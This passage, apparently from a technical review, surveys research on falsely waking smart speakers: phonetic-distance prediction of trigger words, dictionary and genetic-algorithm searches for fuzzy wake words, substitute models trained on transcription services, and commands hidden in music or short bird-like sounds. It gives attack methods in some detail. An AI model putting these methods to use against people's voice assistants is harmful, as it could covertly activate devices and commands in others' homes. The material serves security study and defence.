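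S is the number of phones that differ, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of phones in the wake word. The factors s, d and i weight each kind of change. The group fitted these factors by having Google's speech synthesiser read 50,000 words in ten voices and recording which words woke the speakers. The fitted values were 1.46 for a different phone, 1.30 for a missing one and 0.24 for an extra one.

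"Alexa" has six phones. "Lick" is four changes away because it lacks three of them and has a different vowel. "All acts of" is also four changes away, with two different vowels and two extra consonants. A plain count therefore gives both a distance of 4/6, or 0.67. With the fitted factors, the distance is 0.57 for "all acts of", which did wake the speaker, and 0.89 for "lick". Extra phones add little to the fitted distance, which makes sense for a detector that searches continuous speech, where other sounds normally surround the wake word.

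The group also gave each phone (speech sound) its own weights, because swapping two similar vowels should matter less than replacing a vowel with a consonant. To estimate these weights, they changed one phone at a time in transcripts and used a separate speech recogniser to match the recordings to the altered text. The drop in the recogniser's score set the weight of each change.

The researchers tested the method by fitting the factors without one wake word and then ranking the dictionary by distance from that word. The 100 words nearest to "Alexa" contained 9 triggers with the plain count, 17 with the three factors and 24 with the weights for individual phones. A random 100 words would contain about 0.1 triggers on average. Across all nine wake phrases, including two each for Google and Cortana, the totals were 56, 70 and 96. For Cortana's two phrases, the weights for individual phones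 made the predictions worse.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The speakers had reacted to 826 triggers, but the group kept only the 255 that some setting of the factors could place among the 500 nearest words. Many of the triggers that wake a speaker are too unlike its wake word to be found with this distance.

Even so, the test is relevant to whether attacks transfer between detectors. The method needs no access to a detector's design, scores or weights, and factors fitted on some companies' wake words helped to predict triggers for another's. For "Hey Siri", the 100 nearest words included five of the seven known triggers. Detectors from different vendors evidently share a weakness to phonetically similar words, whereas an attack computed from gradients depends on details that may differ between them.

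The group then applied the distance to phrases of one to three words from the dinner-party transcripts. They synthesised the 300 nearest phrases for each of the nine wake phrases, 2,700 in all, and 132 woke a speaker. "Fresh parmesan" triggered the detector for "Amazon", and "my cereal" triggered the one for "Hey Siri".

Human voices were much less effective than synthetic ones. Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, asked volunteers to record the 89 phrases that had passed for Amazon's wake words. Of 5,251 usable recordings from 76 people, only 150 (2.9%) woke an Echo Dot, and 35 of the phrases worked at least once. Some decline was inevitable, since the original researchers had chosen phrases that succeeded in a synthetic voice. The volunteers also recorded themselves at home on their own equipment, and most weren't native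 English speakers.

The recordings that woke the Echo tended to have a livelier intonation. For "collects", the pitch rose in successful recordings and fell in the others. Speaking speed, loudness and recording quality made no substantial difference. An attacker would therefore have to choose the voice as well as the words.

### A million words of television

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, ran a similar experiment with seven speakers in insulated cabinets. They played 134 hours of 12 television series, containing just over a million words, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the speakers' lights and used software to search the subtitles for the wake word. In the American laboratory, they later replayed the relevant scenes ten more times, or twice for the Invoke.

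The figure of 0.95 false wakes an hour in their abstract is for the worst combination of speaker and series, an older Echo Dot listening for "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Over all 12 series, the same speaker had 53 distinct false wakes, or 0.40 an hour. The Invoke had 54 and the HomePod 51.

The HomePod's results in the two studies are hard to reconcile. Dubois and colleagues found a false wake every 2.6 hours, about 13 times the rate in Schönherr's chamber, which was one every 35 hours. One reason is that Dubois and colleagues counted every wake, including those that never happened again. Only nine of the false wakes, or 17.7%, occurred in more than three quarters of the playings. Counting just those gives one every 15 hours, which is much closer to Schönherr's rate. Different programmes, rooms and software versions could account for the remaining difference.

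Most false wakes in the television study occurred in fewer than a quarter of the playbacks. Although the laboratories in the two countries played identical audio, they had at most five false wakes in common for any speaker, and none for most of the Echo Dots. The British devices may have run different models, but the echoes in the two cabinets also differed. The researchers often couldn't wake the speakers by reading the subtitles aloud.

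The subtitles also give some indication of how often a speaker misses its wake word. Characters said "computer" 60 times, and only 12 woke the Echo set to that word. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Amazon tries to ignore wake words spoken out of context. A simpler explanation is that a word in the middle of a sentence, perhaps with music behind it, sounds unlike a person calling a device. Either way, the 80% missed here isn't the miss rate an owner would experience, and it can't be combined with the false alarms to give a point on the detector's DET curve.

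### Why a trigger works only some of the time

A detector with fixed weights always gives the same score for identical digital input, but a recording played aloud reaches it slightly changed each time, so the score varies from one playing to the next.

This variation matters only when a sound's average score is near the threshold. Such a sound will wake the speaker on some occasions and not on others. A sound whose average is far above the threshold wakes the speaker every time, and one whose average is far below it never does.

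Suppose a trigger's scores on the Echo, which has a threshold of 0.57, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 (a made-up figure). If the trigger works three times in ten, its average score must be about 0.544, just under the threshold. When the Echo is playing music and accepts scores above 0.43, the same trigger would work about 99% of the time, provided the music didn't lower its score.

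Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers woke the devices in at least four of ten replays. They concluded that most of these were genuine recognition failures, not borderline cases. The triggers for Apple's and Microsoft's speakers were less reliable.

Searches like these also miss most of the weakest triggers. A sound that wakes a speaker once in 20 playings had about a 10% chance of waking it during Schönherr's two playings, and then a 40% chance of doing so again in the ten replays, so only about 4% of such sounds would be counted. If everyday speech contains many of these sounds, they could cause a sizeable share of real false alarms even though most would be missing from any list of triggers.

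Besides scores near the threshold, another possible explanation is that the detector may change between playings. Some triggers that had woken the Echo Dots consistently in November 2019 rarely did so the following February. Dubois and colleagues suspected that the Echos were adapting to what they heard, but an ordinary software update could have had the same effect. Some borderline triggers will also work in both of two playings by luck and then do worse over the next ten.

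### What false alarms have cost

In the summer of 2019, news reports revealed that people working for the vendors were listening to some of the assistants' recordings. Owners sued Apple and Google that year, alleging that the assistants had recorded private conversations without being called.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings. A federal judge approved the settlement on 4 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025), and signed an amended order on 22 September. That order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), covers American owners of Siri devices whose private communications Apple obtained through "an unintended Siri activation" between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Payments began on 23 January 2026, and TechRepublic's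 *$95M Payout* reports that they are up to $20 per device for at most five devices.

Apple's speaker had the fewest accidental triggers of any English-language product in Schönherr's test, but even a low rate adds up over many devices. At one false wake per 35 hours of speech, a million devices each exposed to two hours of speech a day would produce about 57,000 false wakes daily. A missed wake word usually delays the user by only a few seconds. The legal risk from false wakes therefore gives vendors a reason to prefer stricter thresholds, which also make it easier for a suppression attack to block a genuine wake word.

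Google's $68 million settlement received final approval on 13 October 2026. Google denied wrongdoing and, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026), settled to avoid the risk and cost of litigation. The plaintiffs complained about misheard wake words, and also alleged that the devices could start recording at sounds such as breaking glass and that Google had sent recordings to outside contractors.

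*Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. In 2022 the court allowed buyers of the devices to sue as a class, but refused to let users recorded after a "False Accept" do so. The expected payments reflect that difference, with roughly $18 to $56 for a device buyer and $2 to $10 for someone whose conversation a device recorded by mistake.

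## Invented words that wake smart speakers

An attacker can search for words that wake a smart speaker by playing it one word after another and watching its light. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) describes an early search of this kind, aimed at commands instead of wake words. The researchers replaced consonants in the words of real commands to make rhyming nonsense, then tried it on Google's assistant.

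Two later projects, LeakyPick and FakeWake, searched for fuzzy words, which are words other than the wake word that still wake an assistant. LeakyPick tried existing words, while FakeWake invented new ones and used them to study what the detectors respond to and to retrain an open detector.

### Dictionary words played to an Echo Dot

In *LeakyPick*, Mitev, Pazii and colleagues (2020) built a device for less than $40 that plays sounds in a home and monitors the network for signs that another device has started sending audio. They also used it to look for words that an Amazon Echo Dot mistakes for "Alexa".

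Playing all 470,000 words of a large English dictionary at one word every seven seconds would have taken about 40 days, so the group tested a selection. They chose words with five or six phones ("Alexa" has six), guessing that a detector would mostly confuse words of similar structure, and added some random ones. Google's speech synthesiser read each word aloud, and the group waited two seconds to see whether the Echo's light ring came on.

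Over several rounds of testing, 89 words woke the Echo. In the last round, the group played each of them ten times:

| Wakes in ten plays | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | elixir, mixer, alyssa |
| 7 to 9 | 18 | alexia, lecture, hyper |
| 6 | 30 | letter, lesser, meta |
| 2 to 5 | 18 | hoaxer, bertha, liker |

"Alexa" itself worked nine times out of ten. The 23 words that worked all ten times did about as well as the real wake word, since a difference of one play is too small to be meaningful.

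Mitev and colleagues describe the Echo's reaction to all 89 words as reliable, which is too strong a word for the seven that woke it only twice. It is also odd that thirty words woke it exactly six times, while only three woke it five times and nine woke it seven times. If each play were an independent chance, a word with a true rate of 60% would wake the Echo five times, or seven times, almost as often as six. Something probably affected the same plays of many words, perhaps a change in the room or in the Echo's software, so the individual rates are less certain than they look.

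The group's count of 89 includes every word that fooled the detector on the device, even any that cloud verification would then have rejected. Mitev (2025), in *Information Leakage Attacks and Defenses in the IoT Domain*, notes that how long the light stays on can show whether the cloud rejected a word.

Some words woke the Echo when Google's synthetic voice said them but not when the group did. Siegert later found something similar with other phrases, although 54 of the 76 volunteers woke the Echo at least once. Single words tended to work better than phrases of two or three. Results from a synthetic voice are therefore a poor guide to how often conversation will wake a smart speaker. This mismatch matters less for an attack, because an attacker can play the same synthetic recording through a loudspeaker.

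### How unlike "Alexa" the words were

Mitev and colleagues reported that 52 of the 89 words had a phonetic distance of 3 or more from "Alexa". They used the Metaphone algorithm to convert each word to a short code based on its pronunciation, then counted the changes needed to turn that code into the one for "Alexa". Metaphone drops vowels except at the start of a word, so "Alexa" becomes ALKS.

"Mixer" becomes MKSR, which is three changes from ALKS (replacing the A with M, removing the L and adding an R). "Letter" becomes LTR, which is also three changes away. A distance of 3 is large for a four-letter code, but the code leaves out much of what a listener would notice. "Letter" shares the "le" of "Alexa" and ends in a similar weak vowel, and Metaphone ignores both vowels.

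Word length also distorts the measure. Nine of the 89 words were at a distance of 5 or more. Recalculating the codes suggests that these are the nine words in the list that begin with "electro", such as "electroceramic" and "electrotelegraphic". Most of their distance comes from sounds after the opening "elec", which is close to the start of "Alexa". A detector that listens continuously can wake before the rest of the word arrives. The weights that Schönherr and colleagues fitted to other triggers are consistent with this, since an extra phone added little to their distance.

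The most surprising words are short ones such as "hyper", which woke the Echo seven times in ten and shares no speech sounds with "Alexa" if the speaker pronounces the final "r".

Different groups found some of the same sounds. "Letter" is on the LeakyPick list, and Schönherr's group found that "a letter" was a trigger that also passed Amazon's cloud check. The LeakyPick list also includes "elector" and "electra", while Siegert's volunteers woke an Echo with "election" and "electrical". These weaknesses evidently don't depend on one room, loudspeaker or voice.

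### Breeding words by watching a lamp

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *FakeWake: Understanding and Mitigating Fake Wake-up Words of Voice Assistants*, replaced the dictionary with a search that invents words and learns from the smart speaker's responses. The group, from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and from Darmstadt, tested four English-language and four Chinese-language smart speakers. Mitev, who worked on both projects, says he tested the English devices and his Chinese colleagues tested the Chinese ones.

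The search treats the speaker as a black box. The attacker plays a word and sees only whether the speaker's light turns on. They get no score or transcript and don't know how the detector is designed. Playing the word repeatedly gives a wake-up rate, from which the attacker can roughly estimate the word's score if it is close to the threshold.

A word that never wakes the speaker provides no feedback to guide the search. The group avoided this problem by starting with the real wake word and trying words increasingly different from it.

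FakeWake used a genetic algorithm, a method of search modelled on breeding. It repeats four steps:

1. The program plays the current words and records how often each one wakes the speaker.
2. It calculates how different each word sounds from the wake word.
3. It discards any word that another word beats on both measures.
4. It creates new words from the survivors.

Both measures are necessary. If the program kept only the words with the highest wake-up rates, it could end up with the wake word itself, while selecting only for difference from the wake word would lead it towards sounds that don't wake anything.

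Five words from the LeakyPick list can illustrate the selection, using their wakes in ten plays and their Metaphone distances:

| Word | Wakes in ten plays | Distance from "Alexa" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| alexia | 9 | 0 | Discarded, "mixer" is better on both |
| liker | 2 | 2 | Discarded, "mixer" is better on both |
| letter | 6 | 3 | Discarded, "hyper" is better on both |
| mixer | 10 | 3 | Kept |
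| hyper | 7 | 4 | Kept |

"Mixer" wakes the Echo more often than "hyper", but "hyper" is less like "Alexa", so neither is better on both measures. Chance also affects which words the program keeps. A word with a true wake-up rate of 70% will wake the speaker six times or fewer in about a third of sets of ten plays, so the program could easily have discarded "hyper".

The survivors then produce new words, mainly by mutation, which changes one piece of a word, and crossover, which joins the beginning of one word to the end of another. For example, crossing "ileqsar" with "ilexsur" before the last two letters gives "ileqsur" and "ilexsar", and mutating one letter of "ilexsar" gives "ilexsur". The words "ileqsar", "ilexsar" and "ilexsur" come from a later test in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which also used a genetic algorithm.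 In that test, "ileqsar" and "ilexsar" woke an Echo every time.

Chen and colleagues found 965 fuzzy words for the eight speakers within four hours. At LeakyPick's pace, four hours would allow only about 2,060 plays, or less than half a per cent of the large dictionary. A search that learns from each result is much more efficient than playing words in order.

But many of the 965 results are nearly identical, like "ilexsar" and "ilexsur", because a genetic algorithm keeps making small changes to words that work. The 89 dictionary words may reveal as many separate weaknesses in the Echo as a larger number of invented words would.

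TU Darmstadt said in its announcement, *Fake-waking voice assistants* (2021), that background noise, volume and the speaker's gender "hardly played a role". The paper's measurements contradict this for some devices.

An invented word might also fail to hide an attack. TU Darmstadt warned that an attacker could use fuzzy words to activate an assistant without alerting the user. But Wang and colleagues noted that the words that worked in their test sounded so much like the wake word that people might mistake them for it too. The search rewards phonetic distance, which doesn't measure how noticeable a word is to a listener. An ordinary word such as "letter" may be close to "Alexa" and still arouse no suspicion in the middle of a sentence, while an unfamiliar word spoken by itself could draw attention.

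### What a tree-based model suggests about the detector

The lamp shows which words a detector accepts, but not why. To find out, Chen and colleagues trained a second model to predict from a word's phonetic features whether a speaker would accept it. This is a substitute model in that it learns from the closed detector's outputs, although it processes only these features and no audio.

They chose a tree-based model, which reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions, such as whether a word contains a certain sound. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP considers every order in which the model could learn the features of a word, and gives each feature its average effect:

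credit(i) = average over all orders of [prediction after adding i − prediction before adding i]

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives an unknown word a 10% chance of waking the speaker. Revealing that the word contains "ks" raises this to 70%, revealing only that it contains "l" raises it to 20%, and revealing both raises it to 90%. If "ks" is revealed first, it adds 60 percentage points, and if it is revealed second, it adds 70. Its credit is the average, 65 points. The credit for "l" is the average of 10 and 20, or 15. The two credits add up to 80 points, the difference between 10% and 90%.

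In most cases, the "ks" in the middle of "Alexa" determined whether the detector accepted a word. A short piece of each of the other wake words also mattered much more than the rest. This could explain why a detector can accept a word that is quite unlike the wake word overall, since it may have learned to rely on one distinctive sound.

The LeakyPick list came from a different search, so it offers a partial check. About a quarter of its 89 words contain "ks", including "mixer", "elixir" and "taxer". The share in ordinary English is almost certainly much lower, so "ks" seems to help. But most of the words don't contain it, and "alyssa" and "elector" woke the Echo ten times out of ten. "Ks" may decide the outcome among words whose other sounds mostly match "Alexa". A word without it can still score highly if enough of its other sounds match.

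SHAP explains the tree-based model, and its credits apply to the real detector only if the two work in similar ways. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods that explain a complicated model through a simpler one, warns that the simple model can misrepresent the original if the original is complex enough. Two models that fit the same data can also give different explanations. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), researchers fitted several models to one simulation and compared their SHAP rankings. The models fell into two groups, and the rankings agreed well within each group but less between groups.

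The words used for training could have a similar effect. The search started from the wake word, so the invented words shared many of its sounds. If "k" and "s" nearly always occur together in those words, the tree-based model can't easily show whether the detector needs both. It also can't show whether the detector has learned "ks" as a speech sound or merely responds to something that accompanies it, such as a short silence followed by a hiss.

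Researchers could settle this by experimenting on the speaker itself. They could synthesise "Alexa" with the "ks" replaced by other consonants, then put "ks" into words otherwise unlike "Alexa", and measure the wake-up rate each time. A large drop in the first test would show that the detector needs the sound, and a large rise in the second would show that the sound is nearly enough by itself.

The first test would also matter for suppression attacks. If the detector does depend on "ks", an attacker could concentrate on disrupting that fraction of a second. But the tree-based model can't generate the disruptive sound. It takes no audio as input and its predictions change in jumps, so it doesn't provide the gradients that Li's group used to compose their music. It also doesn't show the detector's threshold or miss rate.

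### Retraining an open detector

Chen and colleagues proposed two remedies. One screens incoming words for the phonetic features that the tree-based model identified, and the other retrains the detector with fuzzy words as examples of what it should reject. Mitev reports that the retrained model rejected 97% of the fuzzy words. A detector may do well on such words because it was trained on them or similar ones, so a test on ordinary vocabulary is more informative.

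For that test, the group used Precise, an open-source wake-word detector, and played it 49,822 dictionary words. These are the results for "Alexa":

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words accepted | 22.89% | 0.25% |
| Approximate number of words | 11,400 | 125 |
| Miss rate | 6.85% | 5.48% |

Both errors fell, so the whole DET curve must have moved. A stricter threshold alone would have increased the misses. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the toy detector, the gap between the average scores of wake words and other words would have grown from 2.2 to 4.4 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, raising the original detector's threshold until it accepted only 0.25% of the dictionary would have made it miss about 72% of wake words.

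However, the original Precise detector accepted almost one dictionary word in four. Even if a single commercial speaker had produced all 826 triggers in Schönherr's dictionary test, it would have accepted less than 2% of the words. Precise therefore had far more room to improve than a commercial detector, and training it to reject almost any large set of extra words might have helped. Retraining a second copy on the same number of random words would show how much of the gain comes from the fuzzy words themselves.

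The retrained detector would still wake too often for a product. People speak very roughly 9,000 words an hour. If those words were drawn at random from the dictionary, the original detector would wake about 2,060 times an hour and the retrained one about 22 times, compared with the usual target of 0.5. The real rates could be quite different because conversation consists mostly of short, common words that run together.

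The fall in the miss rate is much less certain than the fall in false alarms. Rates of 6.85% and 5.48% would match five and four misses in 73 recordings, so if the test set was that small, the improved detector caught just one more wake word. The result suggests that reducing false alarms didn't cause many more misses, but a small set of recordings can't rule out a modest increase. The dictionary test also used synthetic speech, so human voices might give different results.

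*Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* (2022) also covers training on easily confused words, and includes recordings of such words by 30 new speakers. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) proposes calculating which words are most likely to be confused with a wake word, so engineers could find training examples without searching on a physical device. Its theory also implies a limit to what retraining can achieve, because even an ideal detector would confuse some wake words more than others. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) instead describes a system that corrects false wakes after speech recognition by learning from the user's reactions.

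The FakeWake team could not retrain the commercial detectors because the vendors keep their models closed. In 2018, Amazon was already testing its detector on recordings that had falsely woken its devices, so the Echo may have learned to reject many of the easier fuzzy words long before the project began. The 965 words that still worked on the eight speakers show that the vendors' training left gaps. The results from Precise don't show how many of those gaps retraining would close, or how many genuine wake words the speakers would then miss.

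## Substitute models trained on a closed system's answers

FakeWake's tree-based model takes no audio, so it can't provide the gradients that an attack needs. A substitute model that does take audio can. The attacker sends many sounds x to the closed system, records its answer f(x) to each, and trains a local model g to give the same answers by minimising

sum over all x of L(g(x), f(x))

where L is the loss. The attacker then computes an adversarial sound on g and plays it to the product. This requires no knowledge of the vendor's design, but the answers must contain enough information to learn from.

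A smart speaker's light shows only whether a sound woke it, which gives at most one bit of information per test sound. If only 2% of the test sounds wake the speaker, the average is 0.14 bits. *A Practical Black-Box Attack Against Autonomous Speech Recognition Model* describes a substitute trained on output labels alone, but its targets were models built on an open dataset of recorded commands, not a commercial detector. Vendors also sell online speech-to-text services that return a transcript and a confidence score for any recording a customer uploads, which is much more information than the light provides.

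### Two models for one attack

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind FakeWake, used vendors' transcription services to hide spoken commands in songs. They wanted clips that people would hear as slightly noisy music but that an assistant would obey as a command such as "Echo, open my door". They assumed that each vendor used the same or a similar recogniser in its transcription service and its assistant.

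For each vendor's assistant, the researchers chose ten commands and put the wake word in front of each. They had speech synthesisers read the commands in 14 voices, varied the speed, added noise and sent the recordings to the vendor's service. They kept the recordings that the service transcribed correctly, and in most cases they also required a confidence score above 0.8. For Google, about 1,500 queries of 25 seconds each produced 4.6 hours of training audio. They then trained a small open speech recogniser on this audio and 7.35 hours of ordinary speech. The ordinary speech kept the model from learning only the commands.

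The substitute was only a loose copy of the service. Because the researchers discarded everything the service got wrong, the substitute could learn which distorted commands the service still recognised, but not where recognition began to fail. They therefore combined it with a larger open recogniser unrelated to the target. The program adjusted a song using the large model, refined it using the substitute, and repeated the cycle if necessary, testing some of the results on the real service. In one example, Amazon's service first transcribed the altered song as "I don't", later as "notification" and finally as "clear notification".

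Neither model worked well alone. A substitute trained on 5,100 queries, used without the large model, fooled Google's service with one of four commands, and that command failed on a Google Home. Two open models, used without training on Google's answers, also fooled the service with one of four commands, and none worked on the Google Home. The combined method fooled Google's service with all ten commands. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers needed only 800 queries to attack commercial image-recognition services, and that more than 90% of those attacks transferred.

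### How often whole commands worked

In October 2019, the group played the clips to four assistants in two meeting rooms, at 65 to 75 decibels. The loudspeaker was 5 to 50 centimetres from most devices and up to 2 metres from the Echo. Adding up the results for individual commands gives these totals:

| Assistant | Commands with a working clip | Successful plays |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant (phone) | 10 of 10 | 120 of 300 (40%) |
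| Google Home Mini | 9 of 10 | 185 of 270 (69%) |
| Microsoft Cortana (phone) | 10 of 10 | 147 of 300 (49%) |
| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 177 of 300 (59%) |

The paper reports a 98% success rate, which is the share of commands with at least one clip that worked at least twice in 30 plays. On average, working clips succeeded on only 54% of plays, ranging from 4 of 30 to all 30.

Every clip included the wake word, and the researchers counted a play as a success only if the assistant carried out the command. Unless an assistant was already awake, its detector must therefore have accepted the hidden wake word in at least 54% of plays. The researchers don't report how many failures occurred at the wake word and how many at the command.

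The group queried only the transcription services, not the wake-word detectors, yet the clips woke the devices, so a false-wake attack evidently doesn't need a close copy of the detector. The Echo is the most striking case. Amazon's service correctly transcribed the clips for only four of the ten commands, and it failed on some plain synthetic speech that the Echo always understood. The group suspected that the Echo used a different model or a more lenient threshold.

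Waking an assistant may also be easier than making it carry out a command. The group tested clips from CommanderSong, an earlier attack computed only on an open recogniser. The clips never completed a command, but they sometimes woke Google's assistant because it recognised part of the sound as "Hey Google".

To test whether the computation mattered, the researchers compared eight of their clips with ordinary synthetic speech mixed into the same songs. Their clips worked in 46 of 80 plays. Seven of the eight speech mixtures never worked with the speech at about the same strength relative to the song, but the eighth, "take a picture", worked nine times in ten. Most of the computed clips therefore did much better than similarly faint speech.

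They then made the song quieter until the mixtures worked about as often as the computed clips. After one hearing, 43% of listeners could make out more than half of the command in a mixture, but nobody could in a computed clip. However, two thirds of the listeners heard noise in the music of the computed clips.

### Emulation and substitution compared

Li's group built its emulated model from Amazon's papers and 100 recordings of "Alexa", without using any answers from Amazon's system. The *Devil's Whisper* team used the same standard network for every vendor and needed no papers, but it depended on services that returned transcripts with confidence values. Apple offered no such service at the time. Vendors that offer one can charge for queries, limit them or notice an unusual pattern.

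Even so, using a substitute takes far fewer queries than improving a sound directly on the closed system. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists about 1,500 queries for *Devil's Whisper* and about 300,000 for two attacks that worked directly from a recogniser's scores. At LeakyPick's pace of one sound every seven seconds, 1,500 queries would take about three hours and 300,000 about 24 days.

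Li's group copied the detector's design but could barely check its behaviour, while the *Devil's Whisper* team copied the behaviour of a different system from the same vendor. Neither copy can be used to find the detector's threshold or plot a DET curve for the product.

Success at waking an assistant is also weak evidence that a suppression attack would work. A false-wake attack can add the sounds of the wake word, which every detector for that word must respond to, whereas a suppression attack has to find something that stops the detector from responding, and this could differ between detectors.

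### A half-second sound against an open keyword model

*AdvPulse* shows what an attacker can do when the attack doesn't have to transfer from a substitute model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind *Adversarial Music*, attacked an open network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "go". The network is small, like a wake-word detector, and the researchers knew all its weights. They computed half-second sounds resembling birdsong, each of which makes the network mistake one command for another of the attacker's choice.

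The researchers optimised each sound over random delays and many recordings of the spoken command. For playback in a room, they also used 218 measured room responses, recorded background noise and a filter that kept the sound between 50 and 8,000 hertz.

The attack produced the chosen command 96.8% of the time on audio files. It worked in 607 of 675 plays (89.9%) in an office and an apartment, with the attack sound quieter than the speech. When four people spoke live commands, it worked in 237 of 240 attempts.

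Loudness affected the attack's success, as it did for Li's music. With one person speaking at about 61 decibels, the attack worked in all 50 trials at 55 decibels, in 47 at 50 decibels and in 32 at 45 decibels, which was close to the background noise level. The researchers report no comparison with ordinary birdsong, but random errors would rarely produce the exact command an attacker had chosen.

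The network's task was in one respect easier to disrupt than wake-word detection. The network sorted recordings into ten commands, so a sound that turns "yes" into "no" only has to make one command score higher than another. A wake-word detector rejects almost everything it receives, and a false-wake attack has to push the score past a strict threshold. Li and colleagues showed that short, unsynchronised sounds can work over the air, but they didn't test a commercial product, so their results don't show that the sounds transfer.

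### Old attacks on newer assistants

In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues retried several kinds of attack on commercial systems. They uploaded files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and used a loudspeaker to attack Google Home, Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Cortana. They usually tested ten sounds per attack:

| Attack | Google / Amazon / Microsoft services | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
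|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 9 / 9 / 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time inversion | 9 / 8 / 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 10 / 2 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 8 / 0 / 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Hidden commands are garbled speech rebuilt from coarse spectral features. Time inversion garbles speech by reversing each 5-millisecond piece. SMACK changes the rhythm and intonation of a sentence instead of adding noise. Two other attacks computed on open recognisers failed in every test. One of them, SpecPatch, uses a short sound similar to those in *AdvPulse*.

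None of the services recognised the garbled versions of wake words such as "Alexa", although they transcribed longer garbled commands well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the words of a longer phrase help the recogniser guess the rest, but a wake-word detector has no such context.

Sounds made to impersonate the owner also did poorly. Adversarial clips that always fooled the speaker-recognition models they were made for failed on Google, Siri and Bixby. Cloned voices made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby, and at least half of the best clones failed. The Echo doesn't check whose voice says "Alexa", so an attacker doesn't need to imitate the owner to wake it.

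The survey's result for *Devil's Whisper* is hard to reconcile with the paper's own. If each play had a 54% chance of success, ten failures on each of the three assistants with a matching service would be practically impossible. But *Devil's Whisper* searched for clips that worked on the device itself, and the survey doesn't report how it chose the clips it retested. The assistants had also received four years of updates.

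As a check, Wang and colleagues mixed clear spoken commands into the same music at the same power, and the assistants recognised all of them. In the 2019 comparison, seven of eight such mixtures never worked. Either the assistants had become better at picking out speech from music, or the voices in the later mixtures were louder relative to the songs, which would mean the attacks in the two experiments weren't equally faint.

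Some assistants are also hard to wake in any strong noise. When the survey team played recorded wake words with white noise 5 decibels quieter than the voice, Google's assistant missed 30%, Siri 80% and Bixby all of them. Noise 15 decibels quieter than the voice caused no trouble. An adversarial clip that heavily distorts the wake word may therefore fail to wake an assistant for the same reason a real wake word fails in a noisy room. On Siri or Bixby, strong plain noise would look like a successful suppression attack.

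Fake wake words still worked very well. The team played them in a standard male voice:

| Wake word | Wake-up rates of the three best words |
|---|---|
| Alexa | 100%, 100%, 80% |
| Hey Google | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Hey Siri | 100%, 100%, 80% |
| Hi Bixby | 80%, 70%, 70% |

The survey calls Alexa the most vulnerable, but the rates for "Hey Google" are at least as high. The ranking may be based on how easy it was to find words that worked, which the survey doesn't quantify. The best words were close imitations that could also fool a listener. For example, "hey sirr e" differs from "Hey Siri" mainly in its pauses.

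### Why attacks transfer or fail

These results suggest that a false-wake attack transfers best when it contains features a person would also recognise. The fake wake words audibly contain the sounds of the real ones, and they woke every assistant. The songs in *Devil's Whisper* hid those sounds, and worked on some assistants in 2019 but on none in the retest.

An attack computed on one model can also exploit quirks that other models don't have. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* describes this as overfitting to the substitute, and notes that using several substitutes makes the attack rely more on features they share. *Devil's Whisper* alternated between two models, which probably had a similar effect.

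Similar training data can also help an attack transfer from one model to another. When Chen and colleagues used only their large open model, all ten commands worked on Google's service for telephone calls, but none worked on Google's service for voice commands. The open model had also learned from telephone speech, which may explain the difference.

A sound that barely crosses the copy's decision boundary, the line between sounds a model accepts and rejects, can easily fail to cross the product's. Suppose a clip scores 0.60 on a copy with a threshold of 0.57. If the product has the same threshold but scores the clip 0.05 lower, the clip fails. According to Chen and colleagues, the large model moves a song close to the target's boundary, and the substitute corrects for the remaining difference.

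Boundaries also move when vendors update their systems. Seven clips from *Devil's Whisper* worked on Siri in January 2019, although Siri was already awake and the clips contained no wake word. By July, the clips had stopped working. Seven of eight ordinary mixtures of voice and song also failed in July, so Apple may have made Siri ignore speech with background music rather than fixing the weakness the clips exploited.

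A smart speaker also processes sound before its detector scores it. It may combine signals from several microphones, subtract echoes and reduce noise. These steps don't affect a file uploaded to a transcription service in the same way. Wang and colleagues suspected that this processing removed the hidden commands from the *Devil's Whisper* clips, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the processing from the effects of the loudspeaker and the room.

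If a sound wakes the device, cloud verification can still reject it. In Schönherr's experiments, the servers accepted about half of the accidental triggers for most wake words. If adversarial sounds were accepted at the same rate, one that woke the device 80% of the time would get a response about 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also attribute the failure to the size of commercial models, which a small substitute can't reproduce accurately. Size matters less for a wake-word detector on a device, which may have only about a million parameters. An attacker could train a model of that size, but would struggle to get enough informative answers from the product.

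### Transfer tests in 2025 and 2026

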